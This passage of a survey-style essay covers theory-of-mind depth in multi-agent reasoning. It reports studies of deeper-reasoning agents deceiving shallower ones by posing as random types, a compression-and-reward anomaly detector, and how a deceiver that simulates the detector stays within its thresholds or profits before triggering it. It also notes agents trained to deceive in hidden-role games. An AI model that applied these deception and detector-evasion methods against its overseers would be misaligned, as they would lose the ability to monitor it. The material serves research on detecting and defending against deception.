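No real agent could use these constructions as they stand, because they involve priors over infinitely many programs and a device that no computer can fully reproduce. Leike and colleagues instead offer a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approaches the right answer, but nobody can generally tell how close the current guess is. Similarly, one can guess that a program will never stop, and change the guess if it does. The guess is eventually right, but while the program is still running, nobody knows whether the guess will have to change.

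Their procedure builds the oracle in stages. At stage k, the procedure answers only the first k questions on a list of all possible questions, and rounds each probability to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check that the answers so far are consistent. If they are, it looks for a more precise set of answers that also covers the next question, and if it can't find one, it goes back and tries another branch. The early answers eventually stop changing except for finer rounding.

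Wyeth and colleagues showed that the strategies in all their theorems are limit-computable too. Leike called the solution "purely theoretical" in his thesis, but suggested that the existence of approximations could lead to practical methods. The proofs do not guarantee useful accuracy after any particular amount of computation.

The agents must also share one oracle. Many reflective oracles are possible, because the definition leaves open how to divide the probability that a program never stops. If Ann and Bob used different oracles, their predictions of each other might be inconsistent. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and doubt that it applies to real people, although they think it reasonable for people to model one another as having roughly equal computing power.

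## What happens when the other agent reasons deeper

The idealised agents of the last section predict one another at every depth, but no computer can run them. A real modeller stops at some depth, and the agent it is modelling may reason one step deeper. Alon and colleagues studied how much such a modeller can lose, and whether it can protect itself without learning to reason more deeply.

### Why a shallow modeller misreads a deeper one

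In one version of the interactive POMDP, each agent assumes the other is one level below itself, and agents at the lowest level, −1, are purely reactive. A level 0 agent tries to work out which kind of level −1 agent it is facing, and a level 1 agent also works out what a level 0 agent believes.

Suppose Ann is at level 0 and Bob is at level 1. Bob's type includes his beliefs about what Ann believes. Every type on Ann's list is an agent with no beliefs about her, so the list doesn't include Bob's type. However long she watches him, she will favour a wrong type that happens to fit what he does. If she added agents like Bob to her list, she would be at level 2, and she would have the same problem with an agent at level 3.

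Ann misses Bob's type because her hierarchy is finite. Alon and colleagues suggest that modelling an agent that reasons deeper would break basic logical principles, because Ann would have to model herself from someone else's point of view. This seems too strong as a general claim, since agents that share a reflective oracle can model one another at all depths without contradiction.

Bob, however, can simulate Ann completely, including how each of his actions will change her beliefs, so he can choose actions for that effect.

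### Posing as a random sender

Alon and colleagues demonstrate this with a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender receives one unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing.

The receiver is at level 0 and considers three types of sender. One makes random offers, with each of the eleven possible offers equally likely. The other two are threshold senders. One wants to keep at least 0.1 of each unit, and the other at least 0.5. A threshold sender opens with a low offer. If the receiver rejects it, the sender offers more next time, and if the receiver accepts, the sender never offers more than that again. The receiver therefore does best to reject low offers from a threshold sender until they improve. Rejecting an offer from a random sender achieves nothing, so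 the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

The actual sender also has a threshold, but it is at level 1 and knows all this. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a threshold sender would hardly ever do, so the receiver concludes that it is facing a random sender. The offers then fall sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. A random sender is as likely to offer 0.1 five times in a row as to make any other specific sequence of five offers, so a run of low offers does not look unusual for that type. A threshold sender might also make low offers, but the actual sender plans all twelve rounds by simulating the receiver's beliefs and can avoid offers that would give it away. In the game that Alon and colleagues illustrate, the receiver considered "random" the most likely type throughout.

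On average, a deceiver with a threshold of 0.1 kept 40% more than the receiver expected, and one with a threshold of 0.5 kept 70% more. The receiver got about 0.1 per round, while a truly random sender would have given it 0.5.

The deceiver needs to pose as another type on the receiver's list, here the random type. Removing the random type would not solve the problem, because a deceiver could pose as any other type that the receiver treats better than the deceiver's own.

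### Noticing that no model fits

The receiver has evidence that something is wrong. It collects 0.1 per round, or 1.2 over the whole game, and a truly random sender would offer that little in total less than once in a million games. As with the target that moved towards the prize 60% of the time, checking how well the best type predicts would reveal the problem, but Bayes' rule does not.

The remedy that Alon and colleagues propose, the ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph), adds a check on each type. After every round, the agent applies two tests:

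- **Behaviour.** The agent simulates 200 series of actions by an opponent of that type and compresses each one with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. Repetitive series shrink more than varied ones. The type passes if the opponent's real actions shrink by a normal amount for that type. If the type's actions do not depend on what happened earlier, the agent can simply compare how often each action occurred with how often it should have.
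- **Reward.** The agent simulates how much it would have earned so far against that type. The type passes if the agent's real total is within the normal range.

Two settings, δ for compression and ω for reward, determine what counts as normal. If ω is 0.1, the real total must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals. If ω is 0.3, it must lie between the 30th and 70th, so higher settings are stricter.

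The agent permanently rules out any type that fails either test. Once it has ruled out every type, it stops using its beliefs about the opponent and switches to a fallback policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is what game theorists call a grim trigger. The agent rejects every offer from then on, so both sides get nothing.

At that point the agent treats its opponent as something other than the agents it can model. It has no description of the opponent's goals, depth of reasoning or plan, and doesn't need one, because the tests use only predictions from models it already has. The investor who knows that his broker is aware of something he isn't is in a similar position, but Halpern and Rêgo needed a logic with quantifiers over sentences to express what the investor knows. The ℵ-IPOMDP uses only a list of types and a record of which ones have failed.

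*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) describes a related limit in a separate formal account. In that account, a modeller may attribute greater sophistication to a target than it has itself, but it cannot construct reasoning deeper than its own capacity allows. It can therefore recognise that the target is more sophisticated without being able to follow the target's reasoning.

Without a model of what is true, the agent cannot plan around the deceiver's intentions. It also can't tell deception from other causes of a mismatch, such as a mistake by the opponent or wrong starting probabilities of its own. An unusually generous opponent also fails the reward test, which rejects totals that are too high as well as too low. Alon and colleagues assume that any mismatch comes from a difference in reasoning depth.

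### Smaller gaps and false alarms

The detector reduced the deceiver's advantage. With δ at 0.1 and ω at 0.3, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The deceiver still posed as a random sender, but it had to vary its offers and give away more. With both parameters at 0.3, the deceiver with the lower threshold set off the alarm after six rounds.

A smaller gap does not mean the receiver is better off, since the gap also shrinks if both sides lose. The table shows the receiver's average reward per round.

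| Sender | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiver with threshold 0.1 | about 0.1 | higher at most settings, and about 0.2 at the best |
| Deceiver with threshold 0.5 | about 0.1 | lower, unless δ and ω are both 0.1 |
| Truly random | 0.5 | about 0.4 even at lenient settings |

Against random senders, the losses come from false alarms. With both settings at 0.1, the probability of a false alarm stayed below one half, but at the strictest settings it came close to one. This is largely a result of the design, because even with ω at 0.1, a truly random sender has about a 20% chance of falling outside the normal range for reward in any given round, and the agent never reinstates a type it has ruled out.

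At these rates, the detector is hard to justify unless deceivers are common. It lowered the receiver's payoff by at least 0.1 per round against random senders and raised it by at most about 0.1 against the deceiver with the lower threshold. Even if a single setting achieved both figures, the receiver would have to meet such deceivers at least as often as random senders to break even. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that the detector is too aggressive, and suggest replacing its yes-or-no verdicts with a measure of how well each type fits. They also think an oversensitive detector might explain paranoia in some people, without those people reasoning too deeply about other minds.

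### Calling a bluff

In their other game, one player wins whatever the other loses. One of two games is chosen at random, and the players play it for twelve rounds. In each round, one player picks a row while the other picks a column. The table shows what the row player wins from the column player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
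| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player sometimes knows which game they are in, but the column player never does. The players learn their rewards only at the end.

Suppose the players are in Game 1 and the row player knows this. At level −1, the row player assumes that the column player chooses at random, so it plays the top row, which has an average payoff of 2, compared with two thirds for the bottom row. A column player at level 0 sees this move, infers Game 1 and picks Middle, where it loses nothing.

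A row player at level 1 plays the bottom row instead, as a level −1 player would in Game 2. The level 0 column player infers that they are playing Game 2 and picks Left, which would be safe in that game but loses 4 points in this one. The gap between the two players' rewards averaged 7 points, out of a possible 8 per round.

The bluff fails against a column player at level 2, which expects it. This player takes the bottom row as a sign of Game 1 and picks Right, winning 2. The level 1 row player cannot model an opponent that expects its bluff, so it attributes the column player's surprising choices to random error and keeps losing.

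Alon and colleagues then gave the level 1 row player the detector. Because the rewards were hidden, only the behaviour test could help, and it showed that the column player was not acting like a level 0 player. The row player then fell back on minimax, which means choosing the row with the best worst case. In Game 1 the top row never gives less than 0, while the bottom row can give −2, so the player went back to the top row. The level 2 column player responded with Middle, and both players got 0.

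A shallow modeller loses far less by using the fallback here than in the ultimatum game, where the fallback gives up everything that was left to share. Minimax guarantees the row player a payoff of 0 however deeply its opponent reasons, and 0 is a fair result in this game. How well a shallow modeller can protect itself therefore depends partly on what it can secure without predicting the other agent.

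### Making the threat work

Rejecting every offer is useful mainly as a threat. Once the alarm has gone off, an offer of 0.1 is still better than nothing, so a receiver that reconsidered would accept it. If the sender expected this, the alarm would not deter it.

The threat is credible in the simulations because the receiver is programmed to carry out the punishment and the sender knows this. The detector would not deter a sender that did not know about it, and both sides would lose. Permanent punishment is also a harsh response to what may have been an accident. Alon and colleagues note that if the players could communicate, a warning might be enough.

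A sender that knows how the detector works can also try to stay within its limits. Alon and colleagues allow for this, since their deceiver simulates the whole receiver, including the detector. They compare the result to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it.

The limits still restrict how much the deceiver can take. With ω at 0.1, the receiver's total after twelve rounds would have to be roughly 4.6 for the random type to pass, compared with 1.2 without a detector. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 would then keep 7.4 units, a profit of 1.4 over the 6 needed to cover its threshold. With ω at 0.3, the receiver would need about 5.4, and the sender's profit would fall to 0.6. This helps explain why that sender complied with the detector only at the most lenient settings.

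But the limits are much looser at the beginning. A random sender could easily offer 0.1 in the first round, so one such offer is only weak evidence that the sender isn't random. A deceiver can profit early and accept that the alarm will end the game later. The sender with the lower threshold did something like this, posing as random while this was profitable and then triggering the alarm.

A deceiver that imitated a random sender perfectly would never be detected, but it would also have to be as generous as a random sender. This is reassuring only if the agent can see its own rewards during play. If it can't, as in the zero-sum game, it has to rely on noticing odd behaviour, which is harder when opponents are erratic anyway.

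The agent could instead respond to the alarm by learning to reason more deeply. This would let it understand the deceiver but would take more computation, and an opponent that knew the agent was learning could try to manipulate what it learned.

### How much depth pays

These experiments compare agents only up to level 2. To find out whether the advantage continues at higher levels, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had simulated agents with up to four orders of theory of mind play one another in four zero-sum games (*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*).

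Rock-paper-scissors shows how the orders differ. An order 0 agent expects its opponent to repeat herself, so if she has mostly played paper, it plays scissors. An order 1 agent considers what she expects it to do. If it has mostly played paper, it predicts that she will play scissors, so it plays rock. An order 2 agent considers what she thinks it expects her to do. If she has mostly played paper, it predicts that she will think it is about to play scissors and will play rock, so it plays paper. Each agent keeps track of which order has been predicting correctly and can fall back on a lower one.

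| Agent | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 0 | Clear advantage |
| Order 2 | Order 1 | Clear advantage, usually a little smaller |
| Order 3 | Order 2 | Marginal advantage |
| Order 4 | Order 3 | Little or no advantage |

In Limited Bidding, the most complex of the four games, each player has five tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins. On a scale from −1 to 1, the order 3 agent's average score against an order 2 opponent exceeded 0.1 only when the opponent did not learn at all. The pattern also appeared in a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, so the small number of moves in the standard game does not explain it either.

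De Weerd and colleagues explain that an order 3 agent struggles to model an order 2 opponent because the opponent keeps changing strategy. When the opponent finds that none of its predictions work, it loses confidence in them and goes back to simpler play. The order 3 agent adjusts, which makes it predictable again, and the opponent's confidence returns. The opponent thus gets some of the protection that Alon and colleagues had to add by hand, because it reacts when its models fail, even without knowing why they failed. In all four games, a player can also guarantee an average score of zero by choosing at random.

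Reasoning more deeply helps less when the opponent is hard to predict. In rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, two moves beat each move, so knowing what the opponent expects does not determine what she will do. In that game, an order 2 agent that learned slowly could lose to an order 1 opponent. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, agents seemed to gain more from remembering the opponent's past moves than from modelling her mind, but in Limited Bidding, theory of mind gave benefits that memory could not.

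De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2014) also found a similar pattern outside zero-sum games. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind*, they report that first-order theory of mind helped simulated traders offer better trades. Second-order theory of mind helped further, because traders could allow for competing offers from others, but higher orders again brought diminishing returns.

Later researchers have sometimes adopted this limit without testing it. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, cite the 2013 result as their reason for stopping at order 2. In their game, a player on the red team hunts a general whom the blue team is trying to rescue, and the blue players do not know who is red. The researchers rewarded red players for actions that would make others who reasoned by Bayes' rule less sure of the red player's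 role. Shooting towards the general gives a red player away only if the blue player watching knows the general is there, so the red player has to model what the blue player thinks it can see. The reward made red players better at deceiving others and improved their performance. This shows that two orders are enough for effective deception, but it does not show whether a third would help.

*Agents That Model Agents* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds for the same limit in software that manages mobile networks. It claims that an agent needs two levels to judge whether another agent can be trusted, because it must know what the other should have said. Beyond two levels, it argues, predictions lose their connection to measurements of the network because each level passes on information imperfectly. The data-processing inequality, which underlies this argument, implies that further processing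 cannot add information about the original source, but it does not by itself show that too little is left at level three.

Reasoning more deeply can make cooperation worse. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that giving language-model agents theory of mind leads to effective collaboration only when their orders of reasoning are aligned. Suppose a man and a woman are about to collide in a corridor. If she expects him to keep going, she steps aside. If he predicts this, he keeps going, and they pass. But if she also starts to reason as he does, each expects the other to step aside, so both keep going and collide. The paper's proposed remedy is an agent that infers its partner's order from experience and adapts to it, instead of always reasoning as deeply as it can.
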